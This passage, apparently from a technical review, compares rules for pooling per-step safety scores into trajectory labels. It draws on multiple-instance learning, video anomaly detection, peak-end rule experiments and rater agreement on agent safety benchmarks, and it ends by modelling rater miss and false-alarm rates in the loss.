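|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 49.0% | 27.7% | 35.4 | 84.7% |
| Mean | 36.0% | 48.5% | 41.3 | 105.9% |
| Linear softmax | 45.6% | 42.0% | 43.7 | 84.3% |
| Softmax-weighted average, $r=1$ | 38.2% | 48.6% | 42.8 | 100.6% |
| Attention over scores | 36.8% | 44.2% | 40.1 | 102.5% |

Max pooling missed most of the segments, as expected, because it trains only the highest-scoring frame. The mean, the softmax-weighted average and attention produced so many false alarms that their error rates were worse than that of a model that detects nothing. In one recording without any bus noise, the attention weights were concentrated on frames with low bus-noise scores, so false alarms in other frames went uncorrected, as the formula predicts for a safe trajectory.

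With a larger network and two million training recordings, max pooling came much closer to linear softmax in F1, scoring 42.2 against 45.4. Mean pooling now had the highest F1, 46.8, but its error rate was 101.8%, compared with 78.9% for linear softmax. The best rule therefore depends on how much a false alarm matters relative to a miss, and both errors harm a constrained learner.

The recordings favored averaging more than most safety data would. By the counts in the smaller experiment, a sound that occurs in a recording fills about seven of its ten seconds, so even the plain mean of perfect scores would be about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for the delivery robot's single collision. The softmax-weighted average also had a sharpness of only 1. With about 100 frames, no frame could have more than 2.7% of the weight at that sharpness, which explains why the rule behaved so much like the mean. The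 experiment doesn't test the higher sharpness that worked best on PRM800K.

### Tests with a planted shortcut

Raff and Holt's *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* reports how several methods did on the "poison" test introduced earlier. During training, one kind of item, the poison, occurs only in negative bags. In the test data it moves to the positive bags, so a model that relied on its absence predicts the opposite of the correct labels.

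After training on 100,000 bags, a network with max pooling over scores had an area under the ROC curve of 1.000 on the test bags. Four popular networks, including one with attention over features, reached 1.000 in training but 0.000 on the test bags, so they ranked every negative test bag above every positive one.

Max pooling failed a different test, in which a bag is positive only if it contains two kinds of item together. A network with max pooling scored 0.999 in training and 0.000 in the test, while attention over features scored 1.000 in both. A supervisor might use such a rule by objecting to a sharp turn only if the robot had earlier picked up a hot drink. Scoring each state separately and taking the maximum cannot represent this rule, although a network with memory could score the turn according to what the robot was carrying.

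Raff and Holt caution that passing a test doesn't prove a method correct. A simple classifier that copies each bag's label to its instances also passed the first test, with an area under the curve of 0.998. It ranked the bags almost perfectly but classified only 77% of them correctly, because its cut-off was wrong. RLSF also copies labels, and its majority vote is vulnerable to the same kind of mistake.

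### Video, and a measure that hides poor localisation

Researchers who look for crimes or accidents in surveillance footage usually train on one label per video and test on labels for single frames. The appendix to *Representation--Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares rules for pooling across a video's short clips, with results similar to those for sounds. The mean finds most anomalies but raises many false alarms. Max raises fewer false alarms but misses more anomalies, and it is sensitive to isolated high scores.

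Averaging only the highest-scoring clips struck a better balance. The number averaged is $\lfloor T/16\rfloor+1$, which is 1 for a five-step run and 32 for a run of 500 states. For the delivery robot's short run, the rule is therefore the same as max. In the longer run, a single unsafe state with a perfect score would give a prediction of $1/32$, or about 0.03. The rule therefore suits dangers that last for at least a sixteenth of the run.

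Many video results are hard to interpret because the usual measure combines frames from all videos. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Most of these pairs come from different videos, so a model can do well just by telling anomalous videos from normal ones.

*Look Inside Each Video* (2026) reports that a model giving every frame of a video the same score reached 97.18% on the ShanghaiTech benchmark, almost the same as the 97.74% of a method that scores frames separately. The first model ranked frames within each video no better than chance.

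The same measure would overstate how well a cost model identifies unsafe states. Suppose 10 of 100 equally long runs are unsafe, and a tenth of the states in each unsafe run are unsafe. A model that gives every state in an unsafe run a score of 1 and every other state a score of 0 would reach 95.5%, counting ties as half. But it would also penalize the robot for leaving the depot whenever the run later became unsafe.

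*Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) concludes that the pooled measure cannot support rankings of methods on UCF-Crime, another common benchmark. Every model in the audit also separated normal recordings by properties unrelated to crime, such as resolution, colour encoding and location. The paper recommends reporting how well a model ranks frames within each video. For a learned cost, the equivalent check is whether the collision scores higher than the other steps of the same run.

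## Experiments on how people sum up an episode they have watched

A person who labels a run after watching it has to turn many passing impressions into one judgement, whereas a script applies the same rule to every step. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the early 1990s, mostly with pain and pleasure rather than safety. In a typical experiment, participants report how they feel from moment to moment and then rate the whole episode. Researchers then look for a formula that predicts the overall rating from the momentary ones. Early and colleagues cite the best-known formula, the peak-end rule, as one reason for adding memory to their reward models.

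### Adding moments up or averaging a few

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, contrast two ways to sum up an unpleasant episode. Let $x_t$ be a person's discomfort at moment $t$. People might add up all the moments, or they might remember a few snapshots and average them. The peak-end rule averages the worst moment and the last one:

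$$E_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t, \qquad E_{\text{peak-end}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\max_t x_t + x_T\Big).$$

The two formulas can give opposite answers about whether a longer episode is worse. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, participants read discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience such as loud drilling. One series was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. The longer series adds five minutes of discomfort, so the total rises from 15 to 19, but the peak-end value falls from 8 to 6. Participants judged the longer episode less unpleasant.

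This rules out simple addition but not every kind of averaging, because the plain mean also falls, from 5 to 4.75. Across all episodes, the worst and last ratings together explained 94% of the variance in the overall judgements. Duration explained only a further 3%, a weak effect that psychologists call "duration neglect".

### Cold water, film clips and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose more pain to get a milder ending. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed by about one degree. They used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat.

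Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, although choosing the short one would have minimised their pain. Average discomfort was 8.4 at the end of the short trial. In the long trial it was 8.3 after 60 seconds and then fell to about 5.7. If discomfort was highest at the 60-second mark, the peak-end rule gives 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The rule also fits the choices of the 11 students who felt little or no relief as the water warmed. Their two trials had similar peaks and endings, and six of them chose the short one.

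Daniel Kahneman later wrote *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000) with two critics of his conclusions, Ariely and Loewenstein. All three agree that choosing the long trial does not by itself prove that people neglect duration, since a student could count the extra 30 seconds against the long trial and still prefer it for its ending. The students' other answers are better evidence of neglect, because their choices correlated strongly with which trial they thought had caused more discomfort overall (0.80) but only weakly with which they thought had lasted longer (0.16).

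Fredrickson and Kahneman varied duration more directly by showing 32 students plotless film clips, such as a surgical amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. Each student saw some clips in full and others cut to about a third of their length. The students moved a slider to show how they felt as they watched. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had experienced overall.

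Tripling the length of the unpleasant clips raised the average overall rating only from 55 to 65 out of 100. Even this increase seems to have come from the students feeling worse as the clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the worst and final moments, the correlation between duration and the overall rating was −0.02. Length made no reliable difference to the ratings of the pleasant clips. Students even liked the long version of a puppy clip slightly less than the short one, probably because they were tired of it by the end.

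In the largest of these experiments, *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients at a hospital to an ordinary colonoscopy or one with a milder ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. The milder procedure took about a minute longer on average, and pain in the last three minutes was 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary group. Afterwards, patients who had the milder ending rated the total discomfort at 4.4, and the others rated it at 4.9.

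### How well each feature predicts the overall rating

The table shows how strongly the overall rating correlated with features of the momentary ratings. "Peak" means the best moment of a pleasant film and the worst moment of the others.

| Episode | Peak | Ending | Average | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant films | 0.77 | 0.70 | not reported | 0.13 |
| Unpleasant films | 0.76 | 0.66 | not reported | 0.25 |
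| Colonoscopy | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The film and colonoscopy correlations are not directly comparable, because the film correlations are across clips rated by the same person, while the colonoscopy correlations are across patients, who may use the scale differently.

Duration is the weakest predictor in every row, but the evidence for endings is mixed. In the unpleasant films, the worst moment and the ending were highly correlated (0.91). Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the worst moment, the ending added almost nothing, and the worst moment alone predicted the overall rating better than the two combined. Among the colonoscopy patients, pain in the middle of the procedure was a slightly better predictor (0.40) than pain at the end. In the randomised comparison, a milder ending still led patients to remember the procedure more favourably, but only by half a point out of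 ten.

The average of all the moments was the best predictor for the colonoscopy patients. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, which combined 174 effect sizes from this literature. The peak and end correlated 0.58 with the overall evaluation, or about a third of the variance, and the plain average did about as well. The first moment, the mildest moment and the trend did worse, and duration had essentially no effect.

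It is fairly certain that people's overall ratings behave more like an average than a sum, as Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*. It is less certain how much extra weight the worst and last moments get, because an episode that is bad throughout scores high on both the average and the peak-end value, which makes the two hard to separate.

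### Whether things were getting better or worse

Two episodes can contain the same moments in a different order. In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) applied heat to the forearms of 20 people for 10 or 14 seconds at a time and asked them to rate the overall pain of each application from 0 to 100. One pattern stayed at 45 °C for the first half and then climbed to 48 °C. The reverse pattern started at 48 °C, fell to 45 °C by the midpoint and stayed there.

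The mirror images contain the same temperatures for the same lengths of time, so the sum and the average of the temperatures are the same for both. But participants' retrospective ratings depended mainly on the final intensity and on the trend over the second half, and they rated a rising pattern as more painful than a falling one. Duration mattered little when the heat was constant and somewhat more when it changed. Ariely found the same effects of endings and trends in a second experiment that used pressure instead of heat.

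The last moment may need to feel like an ending to have this influence. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier study in which new acquaintances talked for three 30-minute sessions. How people felt in the last session predicted their view of the whole relationship only if they believed they would not meet again. By analogy, the last step of a robot's run may matter more to a supervisor when the robot hands over its parcel than when a time limit cuts the run short.

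The ending can completely outweigh the peak. Ariely mentions a simulated queue in which people's final feelings affected their overall satisfaction but their most extreme feelings did not. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when an episode ends in disappointment, people may discount the hope they felt earlier. A supervisor who mostly cares whether the parcel arrives could similarly forgive a near miss on the way.

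### Memory, attention and the question asked

People may leave something out of an overall judgement because they forgot it, did not think of it, or did not think the question called for it. The experiments provide evidence of all three.

Fredrickson and Kahneman tested the role of memory with another 96 students, who ranked the film clips for use in a future experiment, aiming to keep the overall unpleasantness as low as possible for most viewers. The correlation between an unpleasant clip's length and its rank was 0.24 among the half who knew about the task before they watched, and 0.12 among the half who learned of it afterwards and had to rely on memory. Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, found that one negative word changed how pleasant people rated a whole list, depending on the word's position and how easily people could recall it.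 In nine studies with 569 people, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, found that preferences between sequences of rewards depended on when the rewards came and when the researchers asked.

Forgetting cannot explain the cold-water choices, however. On average the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, though six thought the long trial was shorter and nine noticed no difference. They had the information but mostly did not use it, so Kahneman and colleagues call duration neglect a matter of attention. The students who watched films also knew the long clips were longer, but estimated them at only twice the length of the short ones.

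If attention is the cause, presenting the episode differently should make people take duration into account. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) found that people neglected duration when they saw an episode as a series of numbers but not when they saw it as a graph. This weakens the evidence from Varey and Kahneman's experiment, whose participants read numbers. A reviewer who judges an agent from a written log might neglect how long a violation lasted for the same reason, and a timeline might help.

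Ariely and colleagues agree that people also pay more attention to duration when they rate many episodes that differ systematically in length. Kahneman compares duration with the number of animals killed in an environmental disaster. People can ignore the number completely when they judge a single disaster, but it always has some effect when the same people judge several disasters with different numbers. Similarly, a supervisor who watches one run may barely consider how often the robot scraped a wall, but would probably notice when labeling hundreds of runs that some have many more scrapes than others.

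A question can also call for an answer that ignores duration. Ariely and colleagues agree that someone asked how painful a colonoscopy was can properly answer by describing the worst moment, but they disagree about how much of duration neglect comes from such questions. Ariely and Loewenstein think many participants thought a request for an overall rating meant they should report a typical level of pain.

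Kahneman replies that the students who ranked film clips were told to minimise overall unpleasantness, so length was clearly relevant, yet they neglected length as much as the students who gave ratings. Ariely and Loewenstein object that these students may have expected the researchers to decide the clips' lengths later. That reading seems strained, since the instructions said that the new film would consist of clips the students had just seen.

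Kahneman's other example, a colonoscopy study from the 1990s, is weaker. About a month after the procedure, 89 patients said whether they would choose another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray. Their choices correlated at only 0.01 with the length of the procedure. But most of the patients had received drugs, some of which can distort the sense of time, and the peak and end of their pain explained less than 4% of the variance in their choices.

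The wording of the question and the drugs do not seem to be the whole explanation. In the randomised trial, researchers asked patients on a questionnaire for their total discomfort. Longer procedures involved more total pain, because they hurt about as much per minute as short ones. Yet the correlation between duration and the patients' answers was only 0.10, and 0.01 among those who had received no anaesthetic.

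### Rating while watching

Asking people to rate a run as they watch it could help show which moments shaped their verdict, but it can also change the verdict. In Ariely's second experiment, rating the pain continuously moderated the overall ratings people gave afterwards. *On the making of an experience* (2000) reports that continuous rating weakens the influence of an episode's pattern, as does breaking the episode into parts. The proposed explanation is that people who rate continuously divide the experience into parts themselves.

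The basic effect also appeared without continuous ratings. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the cold-water experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 participants (65%) still chose the long trial. Given these findings, segment labels like those in RLSF should make supervisors less likely to judge a dangerous middle more favourably because the trajectory ended smoothly.

### From felt pain to a safety label

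Most of the participants judged their own feelings, whereas a supervisor judges what someone or something else did. The doctors and nurses in the earlier colonoscopy research were closer to the supervisor's position, because they rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that the staff's ratings also depended mainly on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to the procedure's duration, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. The staff had no pain of their own to remember and had taken no sedatives. But they were still estimating how something felt, and a procedure can be very painful even if nobody acts unsafely.

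Judgements about the environment are closer to judgements of conduct. Sörqvist and Marsh found that when people look back on a sequence of environmentally significant items, the most recent ones bias their judgement. This suggests that recency effects are not limited to pain and pleasure. However, an item's effect on the environment is a matter of degree, unlike a safety violation, which has to cross a threshold.

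Whether the peak-end rule holds may also depend on how intense the episode is. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* notes that the rule's best-known demonstrations involve intense episodes. When people rated ordinary days, the duration-weighted average best predicted their ratings, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Most runs of a delivery robot are more like ordinary days, so a supervisor may judge an uneventful run by its average but a run with a collision by its worst moment. The same paper describes research in which the influence of the peak and end weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, which matters little if supervisors label runs as soon as they have watched them.

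A safety label is also a yes-or-no answer, so it can hide or exaggerate a change in the overall impression. Suppose a supervisor feels unease on a scale from 0 to 10, sums it up by the peak-end rule and marks a run unsafe when the result is above 7. A run with unease of 2, 5 and 8 scores 8 and is labelled "unsafe". If the robot then drives on more calmly, with unease of 4, the score falls to 6 and the label becomes "safe", although the run still contains the dangerous moment. When the overall impression is far enough from the cut-off, the same calm ending doesn't change the label.

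The colonoscopy trial gives some idea of how often a milder ending would change people's judgment of an episode. Patients ranked the procedure against seven other unpleasant experiences, such as two days in bed with flu. With the ordinary ending, 14.0% ranked the colonoscopy as the worst, compared with 8.3% with the milder ending. The milder ending therefore changed this judgment for about 6 patients in 100.

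A supervisor who must follow a written any-unsafe-state rule has no reason to average over the run, and a calm ending cannot make up for a collision. In the example above, if a single moment with unease above 7 counts as unsafe, both runs are labeled "unsafe". The findings about what the question calls for then become mostly irrelevant, but those about memory and attention still matter, because a supervisor can apply the rule only to violations they noticed and remember. A brief scrape early in a long run is probably the easiest to miss. Letting the supervisor pause the recording and mark violations as they happen would reduce this risk.

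## What labels on agents' trajectories show about raters, and which pooling rule fits them

A written rule to label a run unsafe if any of its states was unsafe helps only if supervisors apply it consistently. Research on learning cost functions for agents offers little evidence on whether they do, because scripts supplied nearly all of the labels.

### What raters are told

Chirra and colleagues chose the rule on the grounds that counting or free judgement would give less consistent labels, but they did not test this. In support, they cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which people chose the better of two short clips rather than marking a run safe or unsafe. Neither they nor Early and colleagues, who call experiments with people costly, used human raters. A person did label runs for TraCeS, but judged only whether a robot fell.

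The main exception is *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026). People watched recorded segments of simulated driving at intersections and U-turns and marked each one safe or unsafe. According to the full version of the paper (2025), they judged safety and how well the car did its task in separate passes, so that one judgement would influence the other less. A policy trained on both kinds of feedback drove safely in 85% of test runs, compared with 63% for a method that learns a cost model first. The people who judged the test runs didn't know which method had produced them. But Gong and colleagues don't report what rule the labellers followed or how often they agreed, and their method never estimates a cost for each state, so the experiment can't show which pooling rule fits the labels.

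Data sets of language-model agents are more explicit about how runs were labelled. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes ATBench, a benchmark of 500 runs, half of them unsafe. A run counts as unsafe if unsafe behaviour is observable at any point. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), annotators judged whether the agent had respected the stated limits throughout the interaction, which is an equivalent rule. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators worked from safety criteria written for each case and could also answer that the agent had failed to carry out the task.

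Some raters are told to tally violations instead. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a data set from the driverless-car company Waymo, trained raters score possible driving paths from 0 to 10. They take off 2 points for a major infraction and may take off more when a path has several violations. If a designer labeled paths unsafe when they scored below 7, a path with one major infraction could pass with an 8, and a second infraction could lower its score to 6. This is a budget rule, except that raters have some discretion over the deductions.

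An agent can also be unsafe because of something it did not do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) notes that most monitoring models check only whether an agent is performing a forbidden action, so they miss obligations it fails to meet. Suppose the delivery robot must report any spill it passes, and it drives past one without reporting it. Each of its actions may be harmless, yet a supervisor could reasonably mark the run unsafe. Training on that label will then raise the score of some harmless step.

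### How far raters agree

Five more data sets come with measures of how well their human labels match. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), four annotators rated agents' runs from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for the risk of their tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators sorted 2,264 actions by computer-using agents into those that served the user's task and three kinds that did not. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students identified the source of the risk in 50 unsafe runs. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked every step of 1,000 runs by tool-using agents as correct, neutral or incorrect. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people marked which part of a computer task each step was aimed at and whether it made progress.

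Some of the figures below are kappa values, which correct for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Data set | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | whole run, with criteria for each case | 97% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | whole run, safe or unsafe | 80% |
| *AgentBoundary* | risk of tool calls, 0 to 3 | 91.5% |
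| *AgentBoundary* | helpfulness, 0 to 3 | 49.6% |
| *ATBench* | source of risk in an unsafe run | 84.7%, with the final labels |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | single actions | kappa 0.84 |
| AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues | single steps | 89.1%, kappa 0.767 |
| OSWorld-Pro, by Wang and colleagues | single steps, four questions | kappa 0.847 to 0.987 |

Both groups of raters judged whole runs for safety, but the LPS-Bench raters disagreed on 6 of 216 runs, while the ForesightSafety-SAGE raters disagreed on 32 of 160. The criteria written for each case may explain the difference. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the runs were different and the LPS-Bench raters were two insiders with a background in agent safety.

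When two raters in AgentBoundary disagreed about risk, their scores were nearly always at least two points apart on a four-point scale. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raises agreement on risk only from 91.5% to 91.7%, but raises agreement on helpfulness from 49.6% to 68.2%. The disagreements about risk seem to come less from different opinions about severity than from one rater seeing a violation where the other saw none.

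Raters can label inconsistently even under a strict rule. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), raters compared possible driving paths and judged whether one added a threat. Raters from outside the research team were less consistent than the researchers, and two of the researchers also gave noisy labels at first, especially in ambiguous cases that called for a strict worst-case judgement. The researchers plan to train future raters with examples and calibration rounds. "Worst case" here probably refers to what might happen next, not to the worst moment of a run, but raters applying the any-unsafe-state rule face the same difficulty, because the rule specifies how to combine the moments of a run but not which moments count as violations.

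A written definition of each violation helps with that. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three raters labelled each individual thought and action with the full definitions on screen. *AURA-Eval* still had to drop eight samples. Four had no clear user request, and the others allowed more than one defensible label for the type of action or for whether the agent had noticed a risk.

Labelling single steps this carefully is slow. OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 hours of human work for about 16,800 steps, or about 18 minutes per step, including review. Its labels also concern progress, not safety, since the team removed tasks with safety concerns beforehand.

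### Runs with both a verdict and marked steps

The any-unsafe-state rule predicts that no run with a safe verdict contains an unsafe step. AgentProcessBench comes closest to the data needed to test this, though its verdicts are about success rather than safety. The table gives the share of steps that experts marked incorrect.

| Tasks | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several facts | 14.0% | 64.6% |
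| GAIA, research on the web | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| BFCL, tool calls over several turns | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 8.0% | 48.0% |

The 472 successful runs contain roughly 270 incorrect steps (middle column), so a single incorrect step does not always make a run fail. The agents sometimes recovered, and Fan and colleagues had annotators mark a step as correct when it identified and repaired an earlier error. A max model with perfect step scores would therefore predict failure for every successful run that contains an incorrect step.

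This is good evidence against the rule for verdicts on results. It is weaker evidence about safety, because delivering the parcel does not undo a collision. But a supervisor who mostly cares about the delivery could treat a near miss the way a corrected error is treated in these verdicts.

Fan and colleagues also conclude from the failed runs that failure comes from many small mistakes rather than one, but their labelling rule weakens this conclusion. Once a step is wrong, annotators mark every later step that depends on it as wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. A single mistake at step three of a twelve-step run can therefore lead to ten steps being marked wrong. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling prefixes, because they consider the correctness of a single step after an error ill-defined.

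The experts could see annotations by three language models. A separate group labelled 100 of the runs without seeing these annotations, and their labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. The models probably influenced the experts' labels a little.

Other teams mark only the first error. For *DreamGuard* (2026), if an unsafe run had no reliable step marks, a language model proposed the first hazardous step and two people reviewed the proposal. The step had to be the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard, so an action that merely looked unsafe didn't count. These marks suit max and noisy-OR but, like those in ProcessBench, can't be used to check whether a high score on a later step is right. Some runs are labeled unsafe with no step marked, because it was unclear from the record where the hazard began.

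A supervisor may also notice a later problem before the first error. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators of failed computer tasks marked both the step that caused the failure and the first step where it became visible. For example, an agent might save a file in the wrong folder at step 5 and be unable to find it at step 40. The supervisor's verdict may depend on step 40, but a constrained learner needs the cost assigned to step 5. If the two events always occur together, trajectory labels can't separate them. Two annotators agreed well on whether a task had been completed, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.88 for three agents.

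*Failure as a Process* (2026) provides similar marks for 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Two people reviewed each run after a language model had drafted the annotations, and kappas for the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Because every run had failed, these marks can't show how often successful runs contain the same errors.

*StepSafe* (2026) covers both safe and unsafe runs, but a language model marked the steps after seeing each run's existing verdict. Every step of a safe run was automatically marked "continue". The marks therefore match the any-unsafe-state rule by construction and can't be used to test it.

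A proper test would have one group of people judge the safety of whole runs and another group, without seeing those judgments, mark every violation in the same runs. None of these data sets was built that way.

### Matching the rule to the rater

Max and noisy-OR both fit a rater who follows a strict any-violation instruction, as in ATBench, but they differ in what they assume about the rater's attention. If a rater notices each collision with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then one collision leads to an unsafe label 90% of the time and two collisions 99% of the time. Noisy-OR gives these same probabilities when each collision scores 0.9, while max gives 0.9 in both cases. Noisy-OR therefore better describes a rater who may overlook things, provided the violations are separate events. Max fits better when they are part of one continuous event, such as seven consecutive steps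 of leaning over a ledge.

A rater who tallies, as in WOD-E2E, should be modeled with a budget rule. The designer should learn the budget along with the costs unless the instructions state it. If raters have discretion, they are likely to use different budgets.

If raters judge a run mostly by its worst moment but also count the rest, as the peak-end experiments suggest people do with felt experience, log-sum-exp or the softmax-weighted average is a reasonable choice. The softmax-weighted average is usually better, because log-sum-exp at the same sharpness dilutes a brief danger much more. Neither suits raters who follow a strict instruction, unless the designer wants the smoother gradients and sets the sharpness high enough.

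If raters take context into account, the model must be able to represent it. Attention over features can learn that a sharp turn matters only when the robot is carrying a hot drink. But because a weighted average is the same in any order, attention can't learn that recent events count for more unless each step's features include its position in the run. A recurrent network can represent both effects, but the designer can't tell from the labels alone whether its memory reflects the robot's situation or a bias in the rater. This matters because the designer presumably wants the agent to respond to the hot drink but not to the rater's forgetfulness.

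### Editing a run to find the rater's rule

Instructions don't always determine what raters do, but a designer can find out by showing them edited versions of the same run. Take the delivery robot's run, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, and suppose these scores describe how the rater sees each step. The designer could make four edits:

- The robot clips a second person at step four, so that step also scores 0.60.
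- The robot stands parked for five more steps, each with a score of 0.
- The collision happens at the last step instead of the third.
- The rater sees only the first three steps.

The table gives the predicted probability of an unsafe label. For the budget rule, each collision costs 1, all other steps cost 0 and the budget is 1.5, so the rater tends to forgive a single collision. The last row averages the worst and the final step, as an example of an order-sensitive rule that a recurrent network could learn. **All of these numbers are derived from the formulas and are not findings about raters.**

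| Rule | Original run | Second collision | Parked steps added | Collision last | First three steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.708 | 0.870 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| Budget | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Log-sum-exp of scores, $r=5$ | 0.329 | 0.437 | 0.226 | 0.329 | 0.408 |
| Softmax-weighted average, $r=5$ | 0.482 | 0.550 | 0.404 | 0.482 | 0.534 |
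| Peak-end average | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Under max pooling, none of the edits changes the prediction. Under both noisy-OR and the budget rule, the second collision changes it, but the parked steps and the order have no effect. Testing more collisions would distinguish these two rules. Under noisy-OR, the first collision has the largest effect and each further one adds less. Under a budget of 25 scrapes, the first twenty or so have hardly any effect, and the ones near the limit have a large effect.

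Adding safe steps to a trajectory shows whether the rater averages over steps. Log-sum-exp and the softmax-weighted average both fall when steps with the robot parked are added. Every other edit also moves them in the same direction, so only the size of the changes can tell them apart. The designer must add steps that the rater considers completely safe, because if each parked step scored 0.05 instead of 0, noisy-OR would predict a rise from 0.708 to 0.774.

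Moving the collision to the end changes only the order-sensitive rule's prediction. Attention over features would also predict no change if the features contain no information about position or earlier steps. To test for context, the designer would instead keep the sharp turn and remove the hot drink.

The simplest test is to have raters label parts of a run as well as the whole, since this requires no scores. Under the any-unsafe-state rule, a run is unsafe exactly when at least one of its parts is unsafe. A rater who marks the first three steps unsafe but the whole run safe has broken the rule, perhaps by averaging over the steps or by judging the run on its calm ending. A rater who marks every part safe but the whole run unsafe has also broken it, probably by adding up small risks across the parts or by objecting to something the robot failed to do.

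Budgets complicate this test if raters scale them to the length of what they see. The scripted labels in the full version of Gong and colleagues' paper use a cost limit that is reduced in proportion to the segment's length. If three of the five steps get three fifths of the budget, the budget rule's prediction for the opening part rises from 0.378 to 0.525. A single collision could then make that part unsafe while the whole run remains safe, which could also happen under averaging.

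Raters give yes-or-no labels, so the designer needs many labels to detect a change in probability. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would take about 50 labels on each version to detect the effect of moving the collision if raters follow the peak-end average. Detecting the effect of the second collision under noisy-OR would take about 100 labels on each version, and detecting the effect of the parked steps under the softmax-weighted average would take about 640. Runs that everyone calls unsafe are useless here because they leave no room for the probability to change. The designer should choose borderline runs and show each version to different people, so that nobody recognises a run they have already judged.

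A simulator can produce the edited runs by scheduling the same events at different times. Rearranging clips from a video would make the robot jump from place to place, and raters might react to the jumps instead of the timing of the events.

### Allowing for the rater's mistakes

Even a rater with the right rule sometimes gives the wrong label. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the probability of marking an unsafe run safe, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability of marking a safe run unsafe. If the pooling rule gives a probability $P$ that the run really is unsafe, the probability of an unsafe label is

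$$\Pr(Y=1) = (1-m)P + f(1-P).$$

The designer puts this in place of $P$ in the cross-entropy loss. The prediction then always lies between $f$ and $1-m$, which limits the loss on any single label.

Suppose $m = 0.1$ and $f = 0$, and the rater overlooks a collision that the model is certain about. With $P = 1$, the model predicts a safe label with probability 0.1, so the loss is

$$-\ln(1-0.9) = -\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30 .$$

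The loss can't go any higher on a safe label. Under strict noisy-OR, the loss on the same label is $-\sum_t \ln(1-p_t)$, which has no upper limit. If the model gives each of five unsafe states a score of 0.999, the loss is about 34.5, so a single mistake by the rater can outweigh many correct labels. The loss under strict max has no upper limit either, but it counts only the worst state, so here it would be about 6.9.

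The cap also changes how strongly a safe label pushes down the scores. For noisy-OR with $f=0$, the push on state $t$ becomes

$$-\,p_t\cdot\frac{(1-m)(1-P)}{1-(1-m)P},$$

where strict noisy-OR has just $-p_t$. If the model gives the collision a score of 0.999 and all other steps 0, the push shrinks from −0.999 to about −0.009. The model treats the safe label as the rater's mistake and hardly changes its mind.

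This protection applies equally to the model's own mistakes. If the model wrongly gives the halt a score of 0.999, a safe label on a run with a halt barely lowers that score. Many such labels would eventually correct it, but much more slowly than under the strict rule.

The effect is worst at the start of training. With 100 states that all score 0.5, strict noisy-OR learns only from safe labels. With $m=0.1$, the push from a safe label falls from −0.5 to about $-4\times10^{-30}$, so neither label has any effect and training can't begin. A designer who allows for misses must therefore start with low scores, or start with $m=0$ and raise it later.

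With a false-alarm rate of $f = 0$, the loss on an unsafe label still grows without limit as the model's predicted probability that the run is unsafe approaches 0. Setting $f = 0.02$ would cap the loss at $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$.

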